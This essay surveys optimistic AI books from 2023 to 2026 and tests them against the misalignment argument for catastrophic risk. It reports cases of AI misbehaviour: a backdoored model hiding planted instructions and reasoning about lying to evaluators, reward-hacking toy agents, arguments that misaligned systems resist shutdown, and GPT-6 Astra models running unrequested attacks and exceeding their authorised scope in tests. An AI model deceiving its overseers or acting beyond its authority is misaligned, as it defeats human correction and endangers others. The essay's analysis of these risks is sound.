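# Optimistic books about AI and their answers to catastrophic risk, 2023–2026

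## The books and the argument they answer

Optimist books about AI argue to general readers that artificial intelligence will do more good than harm. Publishers have brought out several since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. An early example is *Impromptu* (2023), which LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman wrote with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He announced it on 15 March 2023 in a post that the blog Marginal Revolution copied in *First book written with GPT-4?* (2023).

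Four more followed in 2024. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Deep Utopia*, and the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick published *Co-Intelligence*. Salman Khan, the founder of the online-teaching organisation Khan Academy, published *Brave New Words*, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Nearer*, a successor to his 2005 book. Hoffman published another, *Superagency*, in January 2025 with Greg Beato, who writes on technology and culture. In 2026 Peter Diamandis, the founder of XPRIZE, and the journalist Steven Kotler published *We Are as Gods*, and Josh Tyrangiel published *AI for Good*. Mollick's *Co-Existence* goes on sale on 20 October 2026.

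A rival line of books warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, traces it from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) through Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Bostrom also wrote *Deep Utopia*. The warning depends on an argument about what AI systems would pursue.

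### Terms

A *large language model*, the technology behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that engineers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and then train further to follow instructions. According to Kraus, engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive mathematical structure, then spend months running fairly simple optimisation algorithms over trillions of words to refine the numbers. The final numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves. An engineer can read ordinary software line by line, but nobody can work out a model's behaviour by looking at its 500 billion weights.

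*Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and where Soares is president, uses a stricter definition. *The Problem*, an introduction to MIRI's views first posted in February 2025, defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones.

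*Misalignment* is a mismatch, which can be slight or severe, between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Such a system would be misaligned but harmless. The argument for catastrophe requires far worse misalignment, such as a system that gives much too little weight to the harm of disempowering people.

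*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, extinction or permanent loss of human control. Loss of control is the vaguest of the three. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that writers on the subject often leave "control" undefined, and argues that humanity could lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

Misalignment is only one route to catastrophe. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers artificial general intelligence (loosely, AI with a wide range of human-level abilities) that does what its owners want, and warns that those owners would hold an unparalleled concentration of power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that states will demand AI that serves their own interests, and argues that even an aligned system could lead to catastrophe. A book that refutes the misalignment argument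 therefore still needs to address these other risks.

### The misalignment argument

The argument runs in five steps.

1. Developers will build AI systems more capable than people.
2. Training does not reliably instil the goals that developers intend.
3. A system with the wrong goals has reason to gain power and to resist correction.
4. Such a system may hide its goals until correction comes too late.
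5. Building superintelligence before anyone has solved misalignment therefore risks human extinction or permanent loss of human control.

Pessimists use more than one argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, counts 14 chains from 12 speakers in which misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity. Another six chains, from four speakers, rest on the claim that people could not control or bargain with something so much cleverer than they are, whatever its goals.

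The first support for step 1 is that the leading AI companies say they want AI general enough to do anything a person can do. Kraus lists the other reasons Yudkowsky and Soares give: the profit motive, the prospect of AI systems that automate AI research, and the absence of any physical law that keeps silicon below the human level. MIRI wrote in 2025 that it could not comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. It also expects progress to continue straight past the human level, as it did in the board game Go, where the program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing to outplaying every human in three days. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the precedent applies only loosely to science or politics.

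For step 2, MIRI separates two ways of failing. Developers may pick the wrong goal (a failure of *outer alignment*), or they may pick a good goal but train a different one into the system (a failure of *inner alignment*). Thorstad describes small examples that roughly match. One program, rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, came to value the keys as well, and in surroundings full of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. MIRI's own example is evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste guided them to good nutrition until they invented junk food. MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem because developers have no method for putting a particular goal into a system or checking that it is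 there.

Step 3 rests on what philosophers call *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things, such as resources and continued operation, are useful for almost any goal. If someone switches a system off or rewrites its goal, the original goal is less likely to be achieved, so a system that plans well enough will treat both as obstacles. MIRI compares such a system to Stockfish, a chess program that captures pieces because doing so helps it win. On this account, the system doesn't need to hate people, have a survival instinct or be conscious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls the belief that it must be conscious a common misconception.

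How strong step 3 has to be is easy to miss. Thorstad distinguishes three claims:

- power would help with a wide range of goals;
- a wide range of agents will therefore pursue power;
- they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

Only the last leads to step 5, and he thinks the leading arguments fail to establish it. He writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A defender of the argument can answer that a badly misaligned system would lack those scruples. If so, step 3 depends on how far wrong the goals in step 2 have gone, and the example of the program with a bucket on its head does not show that.

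Step 4 concerns what testing can reveal. A system too weak to win a conflict has every reason to behave well until it is strong enough, and MIRI thinks this strategy is so obvious that a superintelligence would be very unlikely to miss it. MIRI compares such testing to giving a candidate for high office power in a board game while he knows you are watching. It also cites an experiment that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in January 2024. An AI system that had received secret instructions in training kept them secret during evaluations and reasoned, rather incompetently, about when to lie to its evaluators so that it would be released. Because the researchers had planted the instructions, the experiment is good evidence that a hidden aim can survive testing but much weaker evidence that ordinary training would produce one.

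These steps lead to step 5 because there is no second attempt. Engineers usually make new technology safe by letting it fail and then repairing it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports this school's view that switching on a superintelligence before solving alignment is irreversible, because nobody could afterwards regain control of it or change its goals. Extinction could then be a side effect, because people need air, water, food and sunlight to live, and a system could use the same matter and energy for other purposes.

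People who accept much of this reasoning still differ widely in their estimates of the risk, which are judgements rather than measurements. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not step in soon. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has said that he would tell governments 10% over twenty years, and in April 2024 he put his own estimate of the threat at more than 50%.

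Some of the spread comes from multiplication. Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which Thorstad sets out, has six premises about the world by 2070:

- powerful AI agents become possible and affordable to build;
- there are strong incentives to build them;
- aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy;
- some of the misaligned ones seek power over people;
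- the problem grows until humanity is powerless;
- that outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on those before it, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of all six. If a reader gives every premise 95%, the conclusion's probability is about 74%. At 80% each it is 26%, and at 50% it is below 2%. Moderate doubt about several premises can therefore lower the probability as much as rejecting one outright. Even a 2% risk is not negligible, since few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing.

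### The nine books

The table gives publication dates, except for *Impromptu*, where the date is that of Hoffman's announcement.

| Book | Author | Date | Publisher | Central claim | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Impromptu* | Hoffman, with GPT-4 | 15 March 2023 | Dallepedia | AI can amplify human abilities | His own conversations with GPT-4 |
| *Deep Utopia* | Bostrom | 27 March 2024 | Ideapress | If superintelligence goes well, the remaining problem is what gives life meaning | A thought experiment |
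| *Co-Intelligence* | Mollick | 2 April 2024 | Portfolio | People should engage with AI as co-worker, co-teacher and coach | Workplace experiments |
| *Brave New Words* | Khan | 14 May 2024 | Viking | AI can give pupils personal tutoring | Classroom trials of AI tutors |
| *The Singularity Is Nearer* | Kurzweil | 25 June 2024 | Viking | People will merge with AI around 2045 and multiply their intelligence | Trend curves in computing |
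| *Superagency* | Hoffman and Beato | 28 January 2025 | Authors Equity | Everyone gains when AI makes many people more capable at once | The history of earlier technologies |
| *We Are as Gods* | Diamandis and Kotler | 14 April 2026 | Simon & Schuster | Technology is bringing abundance, and human minds must adapt to it | Progress charts and cases |
| *AI for Good* | Tyrangiel | 12 May 2026 | Simon & Schuster | People with specific problems can use AI to improve services | Reported cases |
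| *Co-Existence* | Mollick | 20 October 2026 | Penguin Random House | Interaction with AI, rather than replacement by it, will define the future | Research, experiments and experience |

The optimists differ widely in their attitudes to the five steps. Hoffman and Beato come closest to denying that the danger is large. According to Kirkus Reviews, they aim in *Superagency* to dispel public concern about ceding control to AI systems and to establish trust in the companies that build them. They also think that wide use reduces the danger, and they call one chapter "Innovation is Safety". They favour *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a system to many users, fixing what goes wrong and releasing it again.

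Kurzweil devotes the seventh of his eight chapters, "Peril", to the dangers of biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. The publisher's summary of Diamandis and Kotler's *We Are as Gods* uses stronger language: "Intelligence without wisdom leads to extinction." They mean human wisdom. Kirkus Reviews describes their worry as a mismatch between ancient brains and modern technologies, and the summary recommends humility, creativity and flow (a state of absorbed concentration). Making users calmer or wiser does not change the AI's own goals, which are the subject of step 2 of the argument.

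Mollick, Khan and Tyrangiel largely set catastrophe aside. The Australian publisher of *Co-Intelligence* distinguishes Mollick from both "AI evangelists and AI doom-mongers", and its summary stresses practical use. The summary of *Co-Existence* covers only everyday hazards: convincing falsehoods, unpredictable failures and too much dependence on systems that persuade and imitate.

Khan's *Brave New Words* is about teaching, and Cardoso Silva's review (2024) finds it narrow even on that subject because it does not examine how the broader spectrum of generative AI could disrupt education. Tyrangiel grants that AI carries risks, but he argued at an event in June 2026 that society must not reject the technology out of fear, according to the Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Key Takeaways From "AI for Good"* (2026). Neither book answers the five steps in the argument for catastrophic risk, which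 is not a failing in books about tutoring and public services.

Bostrom takes a different approach in *Deep Utopia*, which starts from the supposition that people develop superintelligence "safely and ethically" and use it well. *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) points out that this assumes success with the technological, moral and political challenges of advanced AI. A reader could therefore accept the whole book and still think catastrophe nearly certain.

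Evidence that AI is beneficial does not by itself show that it is safe, so it matters which kind of evidence each author relies on. A system like the one in steps 3 and 4 would also tutor children well and speed up office work, until it was too late to correct it.

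## Superagency's argument from past technologies

Of the nine books, *Superagency* argues most directly from history. In the introduction, "The Techno-Humanist Compass", Hoffman recalls that the printing press, the power loom, the telephone, the camera and the car all met scepticism, and sometimes violence, before people came to rely on them. He and Beato base their case for iterative deployment on this history. A reader can accept their account and still doubt that iterative deployment would work on an AI system with the wrong goals.

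### The argument

Hoffman and Beato sort opinion about AI into four camps (summarised in Jorge Arango's 2025 notes on the book). *Doomers* believe that, in the worst case, misaligned superintelligence could destroy humanity. *Gloomers* think this worry distracts people from nearer harms such as job losses, disinformation and bias. *Zoomers* expect the gains to far exceed the risks. *Bloomers*, among whom Hoffman counts himself, also expect great gains but want developers to proceed with care.

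The labels mix forecasts with policy preferences. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, wants AI tutors in schools and would accept slower development fits none of the camps well. Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of Superagency* cites a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 38% of both experts and the public were equally excited and concerned. The book also gives the camps unequal attention. The interviewer in AI News' *Why Reid Hoffman feels optimistic about our AI future* said the parts he had read seemed to answer the Gloomers more than the Doomers. Hoffman replied that he had written for technologists and for people between sceptical and curious.

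*Superagency* recalls fears about earlier technologies. Fifteenth-century critics of the printing press warned of heresy and misinformation. Critics of the telephone thought it would replace visits in person, and critics of the car complained that bachelors were saving for a Model T instead of marrying. In 1961 *Time* magazine reported labour experts' fear that automation would keep adding to the "permanently unemployed", and a few years later congressional subcommittees held hearings on the mainframe computer's threat to privacy and free will. Hoffman answers that US unemployment is now lower than it was in 1961, and that personal computers and smartphones gave people more self-determination. He concludes that technologies that look dehumanising at first usually turn out to be the opposite.

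*Superagency* acknowledges the objection that AI is different because it may soon act on its own, in ways that conflict with human intentions. It answers that pessimists and optimists alike struggle to foresee the future, noting that the 1960s brought neither permanent mass unemployment nor flying cars. But this is an equally good reason to distrust confident forecasts of doom and of benefit.

Superagency is the gain that Hoffman and Beato expect from AI. Hoffman's website defines it as the widespread empowerment that follows when millions of people get a breakthrough technology at the same time. His usual example is the car, which lets its owner travel further but also lets a doctor visit a sick grandparent who cannot leave the house, so the grandparent benefits from someone else's car. KQED's *In "SuperAgency," Reid Hoffman Argues AI Will Empower, not Diminish, Us* quotes his comparison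 with AI, which he expects to give people "superpowers" of the mind as cars gave them superpowers of movement.

The example is sound but incomplete. Other people's cars also run over pedestrians, and that harm multiplies too as more people drive. Hoffman partly concedes this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025), the transcript of a public conversation. He told the audience that adding superpowers to bad things is "a challenge", and named rogue states and terrorists. Whether the gains exceed the harms depends on who uses the technology and for what, so the number of users alone does not settle the question.

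Kirkus Reviews lists *permissionless innovation* among the ideas Hoffman and Beato promote. Under this principle, people may try out a new technology without first asking a regulator. Adam Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation* makes what its subtitle calls the case for "comprehensive technological freedom". The opposite of permissionless innovation is the *precautionary principle*, under which a technology counts as dangerous until its makers show otherwise. Iterative deployment is a way for a developer to work and does not require permissionless innovation, which is a legal rule. A developer could release a product, watch it and repair it under a strict licence, so evidence that iteration works is not by itself evidence against licensing.

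Two further claims support the light-touch rule. The first is that delay harms people the technology could have helped. Hoffman told the Council on Foreign Relations that he could already foresee a medical assistant on every smartphone that is better than today's average general practitioner and runs for under $5 an hour. He holds society responsible for whatever people suffer in the meantime because nobody built it sooner. The second claim is that restrictions fail because people will create any technology that can exist. Groups struggle to agree on a ban, nations struggle even more, and agreement is harder for more powerful technologies. According to Shortform, the conclusion is that heavy regulation moves development to organisations and countries that care less about safety, and favours large companies that can afford to comply.

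### The deployment loop

Hoffman takes the term "iterative deployment" from OpenAI, which uses it to describe how it releases products to the public. The company releases a product, sees how it fails in use, fixes it, and releases it again. Early versions of ChatGPT invented facts and responded badly to certain requests, and Hoffman and Beato argue that only large-scale use could reveal such problems.

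The loop makes a technology safer under four conditions:

- somebody notices the failure;
- the damage stays limited while the developer works on a repair;
- the developer can trace the failure to something it is able to change;
- people can undo the damage, or at least absorb it and carry on.

Chatbots that invent court cases meet all four fairly well. A lawyer can look the case up, the error spoils one document, the developer knows which model produced it, and a judge can throw the document out.

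Harms are harder to notice when they don't feel like harms. The AI News interviewer asked how the loop would deal with harms to society that individual consumers cannot see. Hoffman gave the example of the fear that AI will make people give up decisions about their own lives. He said that people try ChatGPT and find that this is not their experience, and that if very few experience it, that is a "quasi-argument" against the fear. But a person who gradually comes to rely on a machine for decisions may be the last to notice. Hoffman also relies on the sum of users' complaints and on rival companies that listen closely to them. This should work well for faults that annoy customers but badly for those they like.

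Tracing a problem to its cause is difficult when many causes act together. Hoffman expects companies to employ fewer customer-service staff because of AI. If that happens, engineers won't be able to identify which release caused the job losses or reverse them with an update. Repairs can also fail. Shortform cites 2025 reports that the latest versions of several companies' systems answered factual questions wrongly 33% to 79% of the time, much more often than earlier versions.

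How much damage a fault does before the repair is a matter of multiplication. Suppose that a system causes one harm in every 10,000 uses, that people use it a million times a day, and that the developer needs three days to notice the fault and fix it. Then

harms = (1 ÷ 10,000) × 1,000,000 × 3 = 300.

A developer can reduce that number by starting small. At 10,000 uses a day, the same fault causes three harms in three days. Rare faults stay hidden longer in a small release, however. A fault that occurs once in a million uses would take an average of 100 days to appear at 10,000 uses a day, but about one day at a million. This is the best argument for wide release, and it is a good one when each harm is small. The total also depends on how long a fault goes undetected. At a million uses a day, the original fault would cause about 1.1 million harms if it took thirty years to come to light rather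 than three days.

This arithmetic does not help with a fault whose first occurrence is irreversible, because nobody can fix the fault and try again. Wide use then raises the risk. If each use independently carries a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, a million uses a day would bring the chance of catastrophe within a year to about 31%. Misaligned AI also would not necessarily behave like a random fault. A system that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped, as in step 4 of the misalignment argument, would give its developer a long series of successful releases.

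Hoffman's preferred form of regulation also rests on the assumption that early failures do little harm. At the Council on Foreign Relations he used the example of terrorist videos on social media. He would have the government measure how many people see such a video, require companies to pay auditors to check the figures, and raise the fine as the count reaches 10,000 and then 100,000. He preferred this to ordering a fifteen-minute delay on all posts. The fine for a single view would be small, because "one doesn't really affect society". Unlike a fixed rule, this scheme has the advantage of leaving companies free to find the best remedy. But a fine that starts low and grows with the count would come too late to help with an engineered pandemic.

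Hoffman makes one exception, which fits the logic of irreversibility. He served on the board of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, for eleven years and advocates open-source software, yet he urges caution about publishing the weights of powerful models, since somebody could alter such a model to give advice on making and spreading anthrax. Developers cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, so they cannot fix those copies if a problem emerges. In this case, Hoffman himself wants evaluation before release.

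### Cars and the 1966 law

The car is the main example in the argument that innovation produces safety. Hoffman told AI News that cars can go faster today than the first ones did partly because people developed better brakes, airbags, bumpers and seat belts. US deaths per mile have fallen, which supports him on the direction of change. The figures below are rounded from US government statistics.

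| Year | Road deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles driven |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,000 | 24 |
| 1966 | 51,000 | 5.5 |
| 2023 | 41,000 | 1.3 |

In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set safety standards for new cars. The traffic death rate had already fallen by about three-quarters since 1921, and it fell by about three-quarters again afterwards. The yearly decline was slightly faster before the law (a little over 3%) than after it (about 2.5%), so federal regulation can't account for the whole improvement.

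Manufacturers don't necessarily deserve all the credit for the improvement before 1966. They introduced safety glass, steel bodies and better brakes in those decades, but states and cities also licensed drivers, put up traffic lights and improved the roads. The rate stopped falling and rose slightly in the first half of the 1960s, which is part of why Congress acted.

Seat belts came into common use through both invention by a manufacturer and legal requirements. Volvo developed the modern three-point belt and began fitting it in 1959. Federal standards made belts compulsory in new American cars from 1968, but many drivers left them unfastened until states began to require their use, starting with New York in 1984. Hoffman gives much the same account when he has more time. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that iterative deployment of cars "didn't mean no regulation", that the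 industry pushed back against seat belts, and that society rightly insisted on them.

The 1966 law also added parts of the loop that the market had left out. It required manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects, so that cars already on the road could be repaired. From 1975 the federal government also kept a national record of fatal crashes, which let people notice patterns. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) describes this system as agile governance that can support both safety and innovation. On that reading, the car is a good precedent for iteration under a regulator with real powers but a poor one for permissionless innovation.

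A falling death rate can also hide a rising number of deaths. Deaths per mile driven dropped by three-quarters between 1921 and 1966, but the number of people killed each year nearly quadrupled because Americans drove much more. The Mercatus Center's *Making Transportation Faster, Cheaper and Safer* puts deaths over the past decade at more than 350,000, and The Nation's *The Reckless History of the Automobile* puts them at nearly 4 million since cars reached American streets. If AI follows the same pattern, each use will become safer while total harm rises for decades.

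People noticed the early deaths, but the fixes came late. The Nation describes protesters who held funeral parades for the victims, rang church bells to mark road deaths and called the car "the modern Moloch", after a god who required the sacrifice of children. Human Transit's *The Old, Old Idea of High-Tech Cars* (2023) draws on the historian Peter Norton, who traces how car and petroleum companies worked with government to make car-based travel seem inevitable. The article adds that the carnage, pollution and congestion that critics predicted all came about. Society survived those forty-odd years of delay, and most people would say that cars were worth having, but society could not wait forty years to fix a fault that could kill everyone.

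### How Hoffman and Beato chose their cases

People once feared the technologies on Hoffman's list, and readers now use them or their descendants and are mostly glad of them. He describes them as having met resistance on their way to becoming mainstays of modern life, so the list includes only technologies that succeeded. To support the word "usually", he would need to list everything that people feared when it was new and count how many cases turned out well.

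Leaded petrol would be on that list. Companies began selling it in the United States in 1923, workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the next year, and public-health experts warned about the exhaust. Sales continued, and the country did not fully ban it for road vehicles until 1996. The factory deaths were easy to notice and trace, but the damage to children's brains was not, and no later product could undo it. Asbestos also belongs there, because the cancers it causes typically appear decades after exposure, and builders had put it in millions of homes and ships before the scale of the harm was clear. In both cases, many years of wide use did not lead to a timely fix.

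Nuclear power partly supports Hoffman's argument. It frightened people from the start and governments regulated it heavily, yet it has killed far fewer people than coal per unit of electricity. Where fear of reactors kept coal plants running, caution probably led to deaths, which is the kind of harm from delay that Hoffman and Beato warn about. But a regulator must normally approve a reactor before it runs, so it would be odd to cite nuclear power's safety record as a success for releasing a technology first and fixing it later.

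Even the cases Hoffman chooses are less reassuring on a closer look. Critics of the printing press said it would spread heresy and undermine the clergy, and it did. Hoffman told the Council on Foreign Relations that nearly a century of religious war followed, and he named the transition as the risk that worries him most. Goldman (2025), in *Reid Hoffman's new book touts humanity's 'superagency' over AI*, reports that Hoffman expects the AI transition to be painful too, as he says it always has been with general-purpose technologies. His position is therefore that the benefits eventually outweighed a great deal of suffering, and I doubt many historians would disagree in the case of printing.

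A catastrophe, however, could leave no survivors to enjoy the benefits that come "in the end." No technology on the list could have killed everyone, and if one had, nobody would be alive to record it. The record is therefore decent evidence about how ordinary fears turn out, such as those about jobs, manners and misinformation, but very weak evidence about extinction.

### Whether caution hands AI to others

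The claim that regulation moves development to less careful developers is true only if a rival is close enough to take the lead, more reckless than the developer who slows down, and unaffected by the restriction.

Hoffman's main evidence for a close rival is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model surprised investors in the week *Superagency* came out. He told Goldman that it showed how immediate and strong Chinese competition was. He also said that, to the best of his understanding, DeepSeek had needed access to ChatGPT to train its model, and that he expected large models to help train many effective smaller ones. If he's right about that, a slowdown among the leading companies would also slow the companies that depend on their models. He said that export controls, the US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, also slow Chinese progress without preventing it,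 and someone who wants time to solve misalignment would count that delay as a success.

Cars offer another reason for doubt, because the federal standards applied to imported cars too. A manufacturer that wanted American customers could not escape them by building abroad. A government that regulates what companies may sell or operate in its territory drives away less business than one that regulates only what they may build there. This kind of regulation works less well for AI, since a dangerous model can do damage from a server in another country. Hoffman's worry is reasonable if one country alone bans all development. It is much weaker for audits, testing before release or an agreement between the leading developers, and he has supported some of these measures. He called President Biden's executive order on AI, which pressed developers to plan for security and to let testers attack their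 models, "very well developed and handled".

### Astra in 2026

OpenAI coined the term "iterative deployment", and its release of GPT-6 Astra shows how it now practises it. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said the model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. It began the release on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. According to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), paying ChatGPT users would get access "over the coming days", and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

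This staged release closely follows one part of the book's advice. According to Shortform, Hoffman and Beato's advice includes starting with limited groups of users, setting clear measures of failure and being ready to withdraw a system. But OpenAI withheld the most dangerous functions based on tests, before they had harmed the public. A first stage of a few days is also too short to reveal most faults that are rare or slow to appear, though it can reveal common ones.

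Some failures are better found in testing than by customers, and outside testers found one in GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, reported on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of a pre-release version with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack that the testers had not requested, on targets outside its task, by tampering with software that others would install. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. The attacks were simulated and so did no harm, and the figures don't describe the product on sale because the tested version ran without those safeguards.

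OpenAI went further with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and dropped its plan to release it to the public in October, according to a report relayed by Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised.

Hoffman could fairly call these tests iteration, since testers used the models, failures appeared and the developer changed course. But doing so would weaken *Superagency*'s argument that giving a wide range of ordinary users access is the fastest and most effective way to make AI safer, because here the safety information came from specialists working before release. In shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, the company came close to following the precautionary principle, although it acted voluntarily and could reverse the decision. Keeping a model from the public is also not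 enough to contain it, since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026.

### Hoffman on catastrophic risk

When the book appeared, Liedtke (2025), in *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience*, asked Hoffman about scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton who see AI as a threat to humanity. Hoffman answered that he compares risks with the drive to the airport, which is more dangerous than the flight. He said he does not worry much about a risk roughly as large as driving, but that a risk that could be existential is a reason to put more energy into protection and steering.

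About 41,000 people die on the roads each year in a US population of roughly 335 million, so an American's yearly risk is about 1 in 8,000. Hinton's figure of 10% over twenty years works out at about 1 in 190 a year, roughly forty times as high. By Hoffman's own test, anyone who takes Hinton's estimate seriously should worry. The test also ignores that road deaths leave most people alive to carry on, while extinction would kill everyone, so the two risks would not be equally bad even if each person's odds of dying were the same.

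His view of superintelligence shifted with the setting. He told Liedtke that "some version of superintelligence" already exists, but three days later he told the Council on Foreign Relations that it was not at all clear people would ever reach it. Asked there to argue the Doomers' side, he said machines much cleverer than people might serve hostile humans or decide they had no use for "semi-stupid monkeys". This argument roughly covers steps 1 and 3 but leaves out the unreliable training in step 2 and the concealment in step 4, which are the parts that cause problems for the deployment loop.

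Hoffman (2026) is more direct in *AI for All Americans*, an essay dated 16 September. He writes that there is "genuine existential risk" and that it is complicated. He notes that researchers have resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic in protest, and says that people who build a technology and warn that it may cost lives cannot ask the public to welcome it on faith. He praises the call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow advances in the most powerful models, place independent evaluators inside the laboratories and coordinate government safety requirements. He also welcomes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agrees on pacing and evaluators.

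This differs noticeably from the introduction to *Superagency*, which groups pauses with prohibitions as attempts to stop history. In January 2025 he had also agreed with Liedtke that it was time to ease up on regulating technology. He still opposes a complete halt. He writes that an absolute moratorium by well-intentioned people would shift power towards "less accountable hands", and that the global cooperation it needs is unrealistic. A negotiated slowdown also needs rivals to cooperate, though less than a moratorium does, and he treats that as workable.

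He mainly objects that Amodei's plan does not explain how ordinary Americans will share in the benefits. He therefore proposes a "dual mandate" of broad prosperity and American leadership in AI, pursued while keeping the public safe. He reasons that if companies and governments can negotiate the conditions for safe progress, they can negotiate its benefits too. For example, he thinks the communities that will live beside a data centre should decide whether it goes ahead and on what terms, and local governments should bargain with the companies in public. He says people are right to reject a deal that combines a thirty-year tax break, a secrecy agreement and higher bills for the neighbours. Such bargaining could spread the gains from AI more fairly, but it would not change how developers train a model or test its goals. The essay relies on the evaluators and slower pace that Amodei proposed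 to address those matters.

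## Kurzweil's argument from computing trends

Ray Kurzweil argues from a trend in computing, whereas Hoffman and Beato argue from the history of earlier inventions. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he plots how much computation a dollar has bought since 1939 and extends the line to 2045, when he expects people to merge with AI. Anyone can check such a forecast as new computers appear, which is an advantage over picking examples from history. But the trend covers only the price of computing, and his conclusion also depends on tiny robots in the brain and AI with goals that match people's.

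### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil gives the name *law of accelerating returns* to the idea that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. Engineers use one chip to design a better chip, for example. In symbols,

P(t) = P0 · 2^(t/d)

where P is the number of computations per second that one dollar buys after inflation, P0 is that number at the start, t is the time in years and d is the doubling time. On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the side multiplies the value by ten, growth with a constant d makes a straight line.

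Two points on the curve are enough to work out d. A dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939, according to Kurzweil, in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, his own summary of the book. It bought around 12 million in 2005, as Honigmann (2024) notes in *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*. Kurzweil writes that the amount has since grown about 11,200 times, which makes roughly 134 billion in 2023. Hence

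d = 84 ÷ log₂(134 billion ÷ 0.000007) ≈ 84 ÷ 54 ≈ 1.55 years,

or a little under 19 months. The growth since 2005 alone works out at 16 months, which is the figure Kurzweil uses.

The long-run result hardly depends on which recent computer Kurzweil picks. His summary ends the series at half a trillion calculations per second, nearly four times as many, which lowers d only to about 18 months. The recent rate is much more sensitive to this choice, because the higher figure adds almost two doublings.

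Kurzweil treats *Moore's law*, the observation that engineers keep fitting more transistors on a chip, as one episode in a longer trend that began with electromechanical relays and continued through vacuum tubes before the transistor. This history is his best reason for expecting growth to continue when transistors can shrink no further, because engineers have switched technologies before without breaking the trend. But they have done so only a few times, and the trend does not show what the next technology will be or guarantee that one exists.

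Other measurements show less steady and sometimes slower growth. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in which computing per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years on one measure and every 7.7 years on another, equivalent to doubling about every 20 and 28 months. On the first measure, growth slowed in the 1970s and 1980s and then sped up again. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found a doubling time of 3.7 years on one series that ran to early 2017. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, included new chip types and cloud computing and found that costs were still falling fast, but more slowly since the mid-2010s.

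Small differences in d become large ones by 2045.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth in computing per dollar, 2024–2045 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | Kurzweil's figures since 2005 | about 55,000 times |
| 19 months | His first and last points | about 12,000 times |
| 3.7 years | AI Impacts' series to 2017 | about 50 times |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a computation. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists prices and speeds for recent chips. By its figures, Nvidia's H100 performs about 65 billion operations per second per dollar with 16-bit numbers and about 129 billion with 8-bit numbers. Users can therefore gain a doubling on the same chip by accepting less precise arithmetic. This gain is useful because AI often works with less precise numbers, but it also makes a modern "computation" smaller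 than an older one. One doubling matters little among the 54 since 1939, but it matters more among the roughly 13 since 2005.

The formula also contains no singularity. With a fixed doubling time, P is finite at every date, and nothing unusual happens to it in 2045. Kurzweil's 2005 book made a stronger claim, that the pace of progress would double in 14 years, then in another seven, and so on. Those intervals add up to 28 years (14 + 7 + 3.5 + …), after which the pace would be infinite. In *Appendix L*, a supplement to one of his books, the historian Michael Bess calls this absurd if taken literally. Kurzweil now writes that he doesn't expect infinite rates, and that "singularity" is a metaphor for a change too great for people to understand with their present intelligence.

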